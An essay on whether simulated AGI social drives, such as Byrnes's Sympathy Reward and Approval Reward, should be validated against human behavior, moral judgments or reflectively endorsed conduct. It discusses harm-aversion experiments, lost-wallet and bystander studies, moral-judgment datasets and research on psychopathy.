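# Judgment, Behavior or Reflective Endorsement as the Validation Target for Artificial Social Drives

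## What is being tested, and three human standards to test it against

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn by algorithms similar to those of the human brain, with a built-in reward function to steer the learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has spent years studying how such a system could come to treat people well. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) starts from the observation that people sometimes turn out kind, honest and helpful. If innate drives are part of the cause, programmers might write something similar into a machine.

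Anyone who builds artificial social drives would want to test them before relying on them. One way is to raise simulated agents under these drives and see whether they resemble people, which requires human data for comparison. But there are several kinds of human data, and they disagree. What people do differs from what they judge right, and either may differ from what they would stand by after thinking it over. The validation target is the kind of data the tester chooses, which a simulated agent's output must match for its drives to pass the test.

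### How a reward function turns into conduct

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", chiefly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, begins life with random settings and no knowledge of the world. The genes specify the "Steering Subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, in much more detail. It contains the innate drives, which make pain unpleasant and make food pleasant to a hungry person. A brain-like AGI would have the same division, with a learner that starts out blank and a slot in the source code for a reward function, where the programmers could put anything they liked. Byrnes thinks this choice is by far the most important way they can intervene.

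Reward here means a signal inside the learner, such as the one set off in a hungry mouse when it eats cheese, rather than the cheese itself. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes the drive, a fixed circuit that emits such signals, from the desires a learner acquires under it. Whatever concept was active just before a reward starts to seem attractive for its own sake. Suppose a girl hands her crying friend a toy and the friend cheers up. If the girl has a drive that makes a friend's pleasure rewarding, she gets a burst of reward, and the idea she had in mind, something like "cheering up my friend", becomes more appealing. After many such afternoons she wants to comfort her friends, although her genes contain no instruction to do so. Byrnes expects a learned desire like this to fade once it stops predicting reward.

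Moral verdicts come about in much the same way. A person weighing a principle, such as preventing suffering wherever it occurs, considers various thoughts and notices which ones feel appealing. Byrnes thinks that innate drives, especially social ones, supply much of that appeal. An agent that grew up under artificial social drives would therefore form its own opinions about right and wrong, which its programmers would not have written and could not find by reading the code.

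It is puzzling how a fixed circuit could respond to any of this, since it contains no concept of a friend or an insult. The learner forms such concepts from experience. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that he is stupid. He learned everything he knows about Rita, politics and veiled insults within his lifetime, yet the remark has to set off a circuit that his genes built.

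Byrnes's proposed answer is that small learned predictors connect the concepts to the circuit. In the simplest case, fear of spiders, the brainstem reacts to certain skittering shapes. A predictor learns which of the person's thoughts tend to accompany that reaction, and afterward just hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa can trigger the reaction. Byrnes thinks social drives work the same way. If he is right, when a social drive fires depends partly on what the agent has learned to notice, so even the drive is not wholly independent of the agent's upbringing. That last step is an inference from his model, but it matters for testing.

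### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Sympathy Reward is Byrnes's name for the drive that makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's distress unpleasant. For example, a woman who hears over the phone that her brother got the job he wanted is happy at once, before she thinks about what his salary might do for her. If he had been turned down, the news would have upset her. Her brother can be in another country, because she only has to believe that he is happy to feel happy herself.

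Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for the drive that makes it rewarding when people we like or admire think well of us. Suppose a man cooks for friends, and the guest he most admires tastes the soup and looks up at him, delighted. Part of his pleasure may be Sympathy Reward, since she is enjoying herself, but more of it comes from her thinking of him as she enjoys it. Byrnes suspects that a single circuit produces both drives and that the difference is whether the other person is thinking of us. Approval Reward also fires when we only imagine the other person's opinion, which is how, in his account, it contributes to pride and self-image.

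Byrnes argues mostly from everyday observations that the wish for admiration is innate. Children crave admiration very young, even when it gets them nothing. He would be far more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career. Such observations make a built-in drive plausible, but they do not show how it works or that its boundaries fall where Byrnes draws them.

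Both drives are hypotheses rather than established neuroscience. Byrnes is confident about the division between learning and steering, but he describes his specific examples of social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". A preprint version of his sketch reached its third revision in May 2026. His theory needs groups of neurons that mark another person as friend or enemy, and in the comments under *Social drives 2* (2025) he grants that these are, to his knowledge, "not yet known to science". He also writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that researchers have not worked out all the details of how Approval Reward works in humans and do not know how to put it into a machine.

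A sympathetic essay in the magazine *Asterisk* cites some supporting animal research. One study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and another traced the mouse's response to social isolation to particular circuits in the hypothalamus. These findings are decent evidence for an elaborate steering system that influences social behavior. They provide little evidence about whether humans have these two drives in particular, and the essay concedes that the theory is "far from validated in its details".

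Neuroscientists have not mapped the human circuit, so testers cannot compare the artificial drive with it directly. For now, they have to rely mostly on what people visibly do and say. Byrnes wants an account of social instincts written as readable pseudocode that fits observed behavior, evolutionary considerations and the workings of actual neurons. Simulated agents could help with the fit to observed behavior.

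### What it would mean to validate a drive

Byrnes's 2026 post does not lay out a procedure for this. At its end he names what a fleshed-out plan would contain, including a list of its assumptions and "test protocols for de-risking each assumption", and he judges his present ideas to be very far short of that. The following procedure is therefore a reconstruction from the parts of his design and not his own proposal:

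1. Write a candidate reward function, for example one with Sympathy Reward at a certain strength and a rule for whose feelings count.
2. Raise a simulated agent under it, from a blank start, in a world with other people or stand-ins for them, until it has formed stable desires.
3. Put the grown agent into situations for which human data exist, and record its output.
4. Compare the output with the human data, adjust the reward function and begin again.

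A full rehearsal would need a brain-like learner, which does not exist, so a test run today would have to use something much simpler. The strength setting shows most clearly why such a test would be useful. Byrnes argues that an AI with overwhelmingly strong Sympathy Reward and little else would maximize pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by keeping everyone on heroin drips. If Sympathy Reward were vanishingly weak, it would have no effect. He expects a workable range in between but calls its location an open question. Human data might help narrow it down if humans fall within that range and the tester knows which data to use.

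People also differ in how much a friend's suffering bothers them, and Byrnes explains such differences largely by the varying strength of the same innate drives. If so, a human drive has no single correct setting, and a family of agents that faithfully reproduces human drives should vary in conduct about as much as people do. Byrnes names a study of personality differences as a likely next project because he wants to know how adults come to have different motivations.

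A programmer writing the reward function would also have to settle details that the short definitions leave open. The definitions mention friends and admired people, but many of the cases worth testing involve strangers. Byrnes treats friend and enemy as the two ends of a scale, and he thinks that sympathy grows with how important the other person seems. One commenter under *Social drives 2* guessed that a stranger starts near zero on that scale. Two programmers could both claim to have implemented Sympathy Reward and produce agents that treat a stranger quite differently.

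### The man who hurried past

A man believes that people should help a stranger in distress, and he says so when the subject comes up. One afternoon, late for an appointment, he passes a stranger sitting doubled over on some steps and hurries on. Later he wishes he had stopped.

When a simulated agent is tested in his place, the target depends on which data the tester uses. The target is "help" with judgment data, "pass by" with behavior data, and "should have stopped" with reflective endorsement. If a "correct" simulated drive is one that works as the human drive does, which of these should it reproduce?

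Nothing in Byrnes's account guarantees that a good copy of Sympathy Reward would make the agent stop. The drive makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and one can end the unpleasantness either by relieving the suffering or by ignoring it. Byrnes says people can ignore it by averting their gaze, coming to see the sufferer as unimportant, or finding some reason to believe that he is fine. He finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away, and he explains why they keep looking partly by Approval Reward, since it is pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate. The man on his way to the appointment may have had a fully working Sympathy Reward, and so may an agent that does what he did.

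Behavior data are records of what people did when the choice had real consequences. For the passer-by, the record is that he reached the steps at a certain time and did not stop. The agent's matching output is an act in the simulated scene. That act has to make the agent give up something its own reward function values, or the comparison is meaningless.

Judgment data are people's statements about which acts are right, wrong or permissible. A person can judge their own acts or anyone else's without having to act, and researchers can collect thousands of such judgments using written cases. Researchers can compare an artificial agent with these data only if it can evaluate acts as well as perform them. If the agent has language, they could ask it for its judgments. Otherwise, they would need some internal measure of approval and would have to show that it corresponds to a moral verdict rather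 than mere liking.

Reflectively endorsed conduct is conduct that a person would stand by after calm, informed reflection. It is the hardest of the three to record, because it depends on what someone would think under conditions that may never arise. The man's later regret is evidence, but not proof, of what he would endorse. He may regret hurrying on only because his wife was appalled when he told her, and he might feel differently if he learned that a nurse had reached the stranger a minute later. A tester who adopts this standard has to specify how much information and calm are enough, then give the simulated agent the same chance to look back on what it did.

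A hypothetical choice, a statement of what someone would do in an imagined case, resembles both a moral judgment and behavior but is neither. The man gives a moral judgment when he answers "Ought one to stop?" and makes a hypothetical choice when he answers "Would you stop?" He could consistently answer yes to the first and "probably not, if I were late" to the second. If he says he would stop and then walks past the stranger, his statement was false, but that doesn't show he was wrong about what he ought to do. A hypothetical choice also isn't an act, because he can make it without giving anything up. A dataset of answers to "What would you do?" therefore cannot stand in for behavior data or judgment data without an argument that the answers track one or the other.

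### What the designer writes and what the tester sees

The designer writes the drive, but all three standards measure its downstream effects. Besides the reward function, the scene on the steps depends on everything the agent has learned, who it grew up with, its other drives, and the pressures on it that afternoon. Byrnes compares the adjustable parameters in human genes to source code and an adult's dispositions to a trained model, and he says that we don't yet understand in detail how one leads to the other. He also warns that human drives have always operated in a human body and culture at human speed, so the same drives in an AI might well produce different behavior.

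A mismatch with human data therefore does not show whether the fault is in the drive or in the simulated childhood. A match is not conclusive either, because two imaginary agents with no social drive in common can both agree with the man on all three standards. The first has Sympathy Reward and no Approval Reward. It judges that one ought to help, because the thought of a suffering stranger is unpleasant. It hurries past because its attention is on the appointment, and later, when it thinks of the stranger, it wishes it had stopped. The second has Approval Reward and no Sympathy Reward. It judges that one ought to help, because the people it admires think so. It hurries past because other people are waiting and will think badly of it for being late, and later, when it pictures how the scene would have looked to its friends, it wishes it had stopped.

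## The case for matching what people do

The best argument for using behavior data as the validation target is that a drive should affect what people do. If Sympathy Reward never led anyone to do anything for a friend, there would be little point in building it into a machine. A drive makes some acts more attractive than others, so its strength should show in what an agent gives up to perform them. Two women may both say they hate to see a stranger in pain, but if one would pay £5 to end it and the other only 10p, they differ in a way their statements do not show.

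The argument is stronger for artificial agents. An agent with language could learn to repeat what people say about kindness without caring about anyone's suffering, but a sacrifice is harder to fake.

### Preferences revealed by choices

Economists have long reasoned from choices to preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without assuming anything about the pleasure they get from it. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, she reveals a preference for apples. An economist who watches her shop at many prices can estimate, without asking her, how many pears it would take to make her give up an apple.

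An economist can infer a shopper's preferences from her choices only under certain assumptions. Her choices must be consistent, because a shopper who takes apples one minute and pears the next, at the same prices, has not revealed which she prefers. Her tastes must not change while the economist is collecting data. She must also know what is on offer and take what she wants, rather than pick up the wrong bag by mistake.

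Mistakes are a problem when the preference is for another person's welfare. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, argue that some generous choices are errors and do not express a wish to benefit anyone. An observer who took every gift as a sign of kindness would overestimate the drive to help others.

A preference doesn't identify the drive behind it. A shopper may buy apples because she likes them or because her doctor told her to, and her receipt doesn't show which.

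### Money for shocks

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) had people trade money against real electric shocks to find out how much sparing another person pain was worth to them. According to PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014), a press release from University College London, the researchers randomly assigned 160 adults to be "deciders" or "receivers" and paired them anonymously. They matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold so that a shock was mildly painful for everyone, and told the deciders so.

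Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, for example between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. In half the choices the shocks would go to the decider and in the other half to the receiver, but the decider always got the money. The researchers carried out one of the choices at the end, so deciders had a reason to take every one seriously. The choices were secret, which should have removed the fear of judgment or retaliation. Secrecy would not have removed Approval Reward entirely if Byrnes is right that merely imagining someone's opinion can trigger it.

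On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. Crockett's group calls people "hyperaltruistic" when they put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own.

The researchers also fitted a formula to each decider's choices. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give a simple version. Suppose the more harmful of two options brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks. Its value to the decider, relative to the less harmful option, is

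V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where κ (kappa) is the harm-aversion parameter, a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0, shocks count for nothing and the decider accepts any number of them for more money. As κ approaches 1, the decider will pay more and more to avoid a single shock. Each decider has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

The decider is indifferent when V is zero, which happens when Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ). This ratio is the price of one shock. With money in pounds, a κ of 0.2 means 25p per shock and a κ of 0.5 means £1.

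Since nobody is perfectly consistent, a second formula turns the value into a probability of choosing the harmful option:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βV))

At V = 0 the decider is equally likely to choose either option. A decider with a large β nearly always takes the option with the higher value, while one with a small β chooses almost at random. Including β handles some of the inconsistency that is a problem for revealed preference, because an occasional slip mostly lowers the estimate of β and barely changes the estimate of κ.

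The method predicts choices fairly well. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used a version that also allows for people minding losses more than they value equal gains in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. It correctly predicted 84% of choices in one experiment and 85% in another. These experiments tested whether drugs change κ. In the first, some of the 89 volunteers took citalopram, which enhances the action of serotonin, and the rest took a placebo. The price of a shock to the stranger was 44p on placebo and 73p on citalopram. In the second, with 86 volunteers, levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, narrowed the gap between the price of a shock to the stranger and the price of a shock to the decider.

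κ responds to changes in brain chemistry, which is encouraging because a tester wants a measure that reflects the mechanisms behind motivation. But citalopram also raised the price people put on a shock to themselves, from 35p to 60p, and Crockett and her coauthors infer that the drug has a general effect on how people weigh harms against benefits. In the 2014 experiment, people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm themselves as well as others. Much of κ for strangers may therefore reflect an ordinary dislike of shocks, and the difference between κ for strangers and κ for oneself is a better measure of a social drive.

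The gap also varies, even on the same task. It was 20p per shock in 2014 but only about 10p in the placebo groups a year later. A simulated agent should therefore have to fall within a range rather than match a single figure.

### Giving a simulated agent the same choices

Crockett's group designed the task for people, so using it on a simulated agent is an extrapolation. The agent has no use for pounds, so the tester would need a good that it wants, such as food in its simulated world, and a harm that it avoids. After raising the agent under a candidate reward function, the tester could offer it a few hundred trades, half of which would harm the agent itself and half another agent. The same two formulas would give its two κs. If the agent cared too little about the other agent, the tester could strengthen Sympathy Reward and repeat the test.

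Raw values of κ would not be comparable, because they depend on the units of money and harm, but the ratio of the two prices does not. A person who pays 40p to spare a stranger a shock and 20p to spare themselves one has a ratio of 2, and it would still be 2 in dollars or portions of food. The average prices from 2014 give a ratio of 2 for preventing shocks and about 1.7 for adding them.

Passing the test is informative only if the agent's harm aversion develops from its drives and upbringing. If a programmer wrote the human κ into the reward function, the agent would pass because the programmer had supplied the answer.

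Even an honest match would not show which drive produced it. Yu and his coauthors point out that κ is an exchange rate between money and pain, so two mechanisms could make people hyperaltruistic. People may find a stranger's pain worse than their own, or they may value money less when they get it by hurting someone, perhaps because they feel guilty or expect blame. A brain-imaging study by Crockett's group supported the second explanation. In more hyperaltruistic people, the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's valuation network, responded less to money earned by shocking others than to money earned by shocking themselves. The researchers found no region in which the response to others' pain followed the same pattern.

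Aversion to a stranger's pain sounds like Sympathy Reward, and discomfort about tainted money sounds more like Approval Reward. This mapping is a guess, but if it is right, a tester who adjusted Sympathy Reward until the agent's κ looked human would be adjusting the wrong drive.

More behavior data could help, provided that the tester varies what people have to give up. *Social redistribution of pain and money* (2015) describes an experiment in which people divided shocks between themselves and someone else, with no money to be made from them. Only 15 of 47 participants kept more than half of the shocks, whereas over half of the participants in Crockett's task were hyperaltruistic. One explanation is that people are especially reluctant to profit from another person's pain. The preference for sparing others over oneself also seems to disappear when relief takes physical effort. *Avoiding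 Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports that people worked about as hard to spare a stranger shocks as to spare themselves.

People look much less generous when they have to accept pain for someone else's gain. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) offered 63 participants combinations of money and shocks and varied who would receive each. These participants were also reluctant to earn money by hurting someone else, but they accepted the fewest offers when they would take the shocks and the other person would get the money. Those who were generous in one situation were not reliably generous in the other. The deciders in the 2014 study were not especially generous with money either, giving away an average of 20% of their winnings when the researchers invited them to donate to charity.

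These differences are useful to a tester because an agent with the wrong drives might match people on one task by luck, but it is less likely to be generous and selfish in all the same situations as people.

### Fights and lost wallets

Few people ever have to decide whether to shock a stranger for money, so the behavior standard also needs records from ordinary life. These records bear on a common worry about copying human conduct, that people behave badly. Researchers have questioned the story, taught to many psychology students, that 38 bystanders watched for half an hour and did nothing while a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. But the story prompted John Darley and Bibb Latané to run experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. This "bystander effect" has been replicated many times.

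In *Would I be Helped*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined 219 surveillance clips of public conflicts, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence, in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

This figure is much higher than the chance that a given person helps. The average clip showed about 16 bystanders, of whom just under 4 intervened. A simulated crowd of 16 agents would produce help about nine times in ten even if each agent, acting independently, helped only one time in seven. A tester therefore can't infer much about the strength of any one agent's drive from how often the crowd produces help. Philpot and colleagues also note that their study did not test whether a person is less likely to help when others are present than when alone.

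Their way of counting makes the figures even harder to turn into a target. They counted calming gestures and consoling the victim as intervention, which may have raised the rate, but the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who only shouted at the fighters to stop. All the cameras were in city centers, many near bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. They also counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, including any friends of the opponents. Since Byrnes expects sympathy to be stronger toward friends, a tester interested in how people treat strangers would need to know which bystanders were friends.

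Alain Cohn and three colleagues collected much more data for *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019). They handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries and checked whether the recipients contacted the owner. According to the University of Michigan, 40% did so when the wallet contained no money and 51% when it contained a small sum. The increase appeared in 38 of the 40 countries.

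The reporting rate was 51% for wallets with the smaller sum and 72% for those with about $94. This difference partly reflects a different set of countries, because the researchers tried the larger sum in only three, according to The Economist. In those three countries, the larger sum raised reporting by about ten percentage points over the smaller one.

Most of the 299 Americans whom Cohn's team surveyed wrongly predicted that people would be more likely to keep a wallet with more money in it, and academic economists made the same mistake. This favors the behavior standard, because a tester who relied on these predictions would have chosen the wrong target.

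The researchers attribute the pattern to concern for the owner combined with a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. In some countries they also varied the wallet's other contents. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that recipients were more likely to write if the wallet held a key. A key is useful only to its owner, so this looks like concern for the owner. The dislike of seeing oneself as a thief is closer to Approval Reward. As with the shocks, one act can draw on both drives.

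Critics have questioned what the wallet study measured. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that seeing someone apparently choose to hand in a wallet instead of keeping it prompted the recipient to be honest too. Someone who is alone when they find a wallet on the pavement gets no such prompt. Silicon Canals points out that the main outcome was whether the recipient emailed the owner, not whether the wallet was returned. A recipient who put it in a drawer and waited for the owner to come in would have counted as a failure.

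In these records, ordinary conduct looks better than the Genovese story suggests, but well short of admirable. Victims of public conflicts usually got help from someone, though most bystanders left it to others, and about half of the people who received a wallet with a little money in it never wrote to its owner. An agent that always helped and always wrote would fail a test of whether its behavior matched these data.

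### Which behavior counts

Neuroscientists have not agreed on how to measure social motivation. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experimental studies that used the term "social reward", 276 of them on humans and the rest on animals, and found no consensus on what makes a reward social. Researchers have applied the term to smiles, attractive faces, signs of approval and sharing things with others. They also disagree about whether such rewards are innate or acquire their value through links to needs such as food and shelter, which matters to anyone trying to copy a drive rather than a learned desire.

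Few of the human studies measured what people would give up, with payment and effort each measured in less than 10%. Far more recorded brain activity (44%) or participants' ratings (34%) as the reward arrived, and a quarter measured speed or accuracy while participants were expecting it. Animal studies measured effort somewhat more often, in 17% of cases. The review covers only work that uses the exact term, so it may miss relevant experiments that use others, such as "social incentive".

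A dataset labeled "social reward" is therefore not necessarily a suitable validation target. Pressing a button a few milliseconds faster for a smiling face is behavior, but it takes almost no effort and has little to do with whether someone would stop for a stranger on the steps. The tester has to choose a measure that fits the drive. For Sympathy Reward, a suitable measure might be how much people pay to relieve someone's pain when nobody will find out. For Approval Reward, it might be how much they pay to have someone they admire hear about a good deed. Testers would be wise to choose the measures before running the agent, because there are so many that almost any agent could pass at least one.

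### Lapses

The main objection to the behavior standard is that people often fail to do what they think best. When the man late for his appointment hurries past the stranger, his behavior reflects his hurry as well as his sympathy. Fitting κ does not solve this. β mostly absorbs slips that go in all directions, but if nearly everyone in the data was in a hurry, the fitted drive would look weak. A designer who copied it might build an agent that neglects strangers even when it has plenty of time.

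Defenders of the standard can reply that a copied drive ought to lapse where the human one does. In Byrnes's account, people can escape the discomfort of seeing someone suffer by looking away, so some lapses are part of how Sympathy Reward works. An agent that never looked away would probably have a different drive, even if it were pleasant to be around. A tester who removed every lapse from the human data before making the comparison would also remove some of the best evidence about the drive.

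This reply requires the simulation to reproduce the pressures people face as well as their choices. An agent that is never late or tired might stop for strangers more often than people do, even if its Sympathy Reward perfectly copied the human one. An agent that hurries past because it has not noticed anyone on the steps would match the record for the wrong reason. The tester would have to vary how hurried the agent is and check whether its helping declines as people's does. Even then, it may be hard to separate the effect of the drive from that of the circumstances. The reply also works only for a fidelity test, which asks whether an artificial drive works like the human one. Matching the human rate is not enough for a designer who wants an agent that stops for the stranger.

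## The case for matching what people judge right

If asked, the man who hurried past the stranger will say that people ought to stop. For a designer who wants an agent that stops, his answer looks like a better target than his conduct. He answers when he is not late for anything, so his answer reflects his view of strangers in distress rather than the time pressure he was under that afternoon. He has even less to gain by distorting his answer when he judges somebody else's act.

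Judgments also express the norms that people want one another to follow. Parents, for example, teach their children what they think is right rather than how people around them usually behave.

Judgments are also easier to collect than behavior. Cohn's team had to hand in thousands of wallets to learn how people treat one kind of lost property, whereas a website can collect millions of judgments about all sorts of situations. People can even judge situations that are too rare or harmful to stage, such as whom a technician should save when fumes are filling a hospital. Designers have most reason to worry about an AI's conduct in emergencies like this, and there may never be enough behavior data about them.

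### Two large collections of judgments

The best-known collections were built to guide machines directly, not to test artificial drives, so using them as a validation target is an extrapolation.

In 2016 researchers launched the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars. According to Inside Science, players saw scenarios with unavoidable accidents and decided which lives the car would spare. The potential victims differed in age, gender, fitness and species. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages, from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

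The responses were spread unevenly across countries. MIT News reported that 130 countries had at least 100 responses, which leaves about 100 countries and territories with fewer. The players volunteered for an online game and were not a representative sample. Awad and colleagues also found three major clusters of countries with different preferences, and the differences correlated with institutions and cultural traits. Averaging the answers from all three clusters could produce a target that people in none of them accept.

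The game also gave players no way to say whether an act was wrong. They had to pick one of two outcomes even if they thought both were permissible. Their answers are closer to preferences about how cars should behave than to moral verdicts, and they reveal little about everyday kindness.

The Commonsense Norm Bank covers more ordinary situations. Researchers compiled its 1.7 million examples to train Delphi, an AI system that answers moral questions (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They took the examples from existing datasets of social norms, everyday moral judgments, short moral stories and social biases such as racism. Paid online crowdworkers had supplied the judgments, and the researchers kept them unchanged.

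*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, doubts that the Norm Bank is a representative sample of situations that call for moral judgment, or that anyone knows what such a sample would look like. The dataset includes medical advice, which is not about morality. The word "should" is also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about the person's desires, their goals or the rules, and the critique counts only the last as ethical. The man on his way to his appointment could likewise say that he should keep walking, meaning only that he will be late if he doesn't.

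Better questions and sampling could fix many of these faults. A deeper problem is that Delphi learned to produce moral judgments from other people's judgments, without any built-in drive that made suffering unpleasant. It might do well on a test that compares its answers with human ones, but only because it had copied human judgments. A brain-like agent need not learn morality this way, but any realistic childhood includes adults who say what is right and wrong, and the agent could learn their verdicts much as it learns the names of colors.

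### Whether a sincere judgment carries a motive

Defenders of the judgment standard might reply that an agent that only repeats verdicts isn't making moral judgments. Philosophers have long disputed this. Motivational internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without being motivated, at least a little, to do it. Externalists deny this, and most of them think a judgment moves someone only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to help others or to be a moral person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains, contemporary internalists do not think the motivation always wins. Stronger desires can override it, and depression or weakness of will can defeat it.

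Internalists point out that motives closely follow judgments. Suppose a woman who thinks abortion is wrong joins protests outside a clinic, and then a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. Most people would expect her to stop protesting. Michael Smith, an internalist, argues that the nature of moral judgment itself best explains this change. Externalists reply that a good person has a standing desire to do what is right, so her motives change when her opinion does.

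Much of the dispute concerns the amoralist, a hypothetical person who makes moral judgments but is unmoved by them. Externalists say such a person is easy to imagine. Internalists answer that he must either misunderstand moral words or be insincere, like an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge his crime was "wrong" only because he wants a shorter sentence.

A harder case for internalists is a woman who works for the sick and poor for 20 years and then decides she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to help but no longer feels motivated to. She seems sincere, and she knows what "ought" means. Some internalists now claim only that a judgment like hers must be connected to other judgments that did come with motivation, such as her earlier ones.

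Internalism does not rescue the judgment standard. It implies that an agent that sincerely judges that one ought to help has some motive to help, but the tester hears only the agent's answer. If a sincere judgment requires motivation, the tester has to check the agent's motives before counting its answer as a moral judgment, and the tester was using the test to find out about those motives. Internalism also does not specify how strong the motive is, and the strength of Sympathy Reward is one of the settings the tester is trying to determine.

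Under externalism, whether a moral judgment motivates someone depends on what else that person wants. David Brink, an externalist, observes that if sympathy is a deep and widely shared part of human psychology, most people will have some desire to do what they judge right, even though moral judgment itself doesn't guarantee that desire. People's judgments would then be a fair guide to their motivation. A tester cannot assume the same of an artificial agent, because it is an open question whether the agent has anything like human sympathy. These philosophers were not writing about tests of artificial drives, so the consequences for testers are inferences from their views.

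### Offenders who gave ordinary answers

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder, may be real-life amoralists. They are callous, feel little guilt or empathy and often behave antisocially. If they still make the same moral judgments as other people, then a person can judge normally while caring very little about others.

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 healthy men who had committed no offense. Each man read 21 dilemmas about harming someone for some benefit. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. In the other 14, it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

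All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care. But the study included only 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit others, these men accepted the harm at rates 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the other groups.

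Another problem is that the men answered yes or no to "Would you X?", which is a question about a hypothetical choice rather than a moral judgment. They also filled in a questionnaire that is better evidence about judgment, since it included questions such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. The psychopathic offenders averaged 276 on it, the other offenders 290 and the healthy men 286, and these differences were not significant either.

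In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 French university students ten dilemmas, including one about diverting deadly fumes from 53 hospital patients to a room where one patient is asleep. For each dilemma, the students said whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students who scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Ten extra points on the part of the scale that measures emotional coldness and manipulativeness raised the odds that a student would choose to act by about half, but had no detectable effect on judgments of acceptability.

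This result is only suggestive. None of the students came from a clinical or criminal population, 91 of the 102 were women, and the effect of the total psychopathy score on choices barely reached statistical significance. Tassy and colleagues propose that the wording of the question explains why earlier studies disagreed, and they count Cima's study among those that asked for a moral judgment. But Cima's paper gives the wording as "Would you X?", so the explanation does not fit that study.

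A larger body of evidence suggests that psychopathic people's moral judgments differ only slightly from other people's. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with atypical responses to sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with atypical moral reasoning. Squared, these correlations imply that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers, so a tester who had only the answers could hardly tell who lacked guilt and empathy.

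The subject of the judgment matters, though. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm to be more permissible than other offenders did. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgments about frightening people but barely affected judgments about hurting them physically. The judgments about fear also predicted instrumental aggression, or aggression used to get something. Psychopathy makes people less sensitive to others' fear, so judgments may reveal a weak drive when they concern an emotion the drive responds to. A tester interested in Sympathy Reward might therefore learn more by asking about frightening a child than about trolley problems.

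### Social knowledge after brain damage

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can severely impair people's conduct while leaving much of their knowledge intact. One patient, EVR, had a successful career and a happy marriage before surgery for a tumor there. Afterward he divorced twice and went bankrupt through disastrous business ventures. Yet Saver and Damasio reported in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient* (1991) that he could still retrieve social knowledge and reason with it.

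EVR is a single case, but Greene and Haidt (2002) describe the same contrast in a review of research on patients with frontal brain damage, who keep their abstract social knowledge "in spite of their disastrous real-life judgment". These patients also have abnormal skin-conductance responses, a sign that their bodies do not react normally to emotional events.

The philosopher Adina Roskies calls such patients a "walking counterexample" to internalism, because they appear to make sincere moral judgments without being motivated by them. Her critics reply that the patients may be motivated, or that they may no longer make genuine moral judgments. Roskies wrote in 2007 that researchers had not yet done the best-designed tests.

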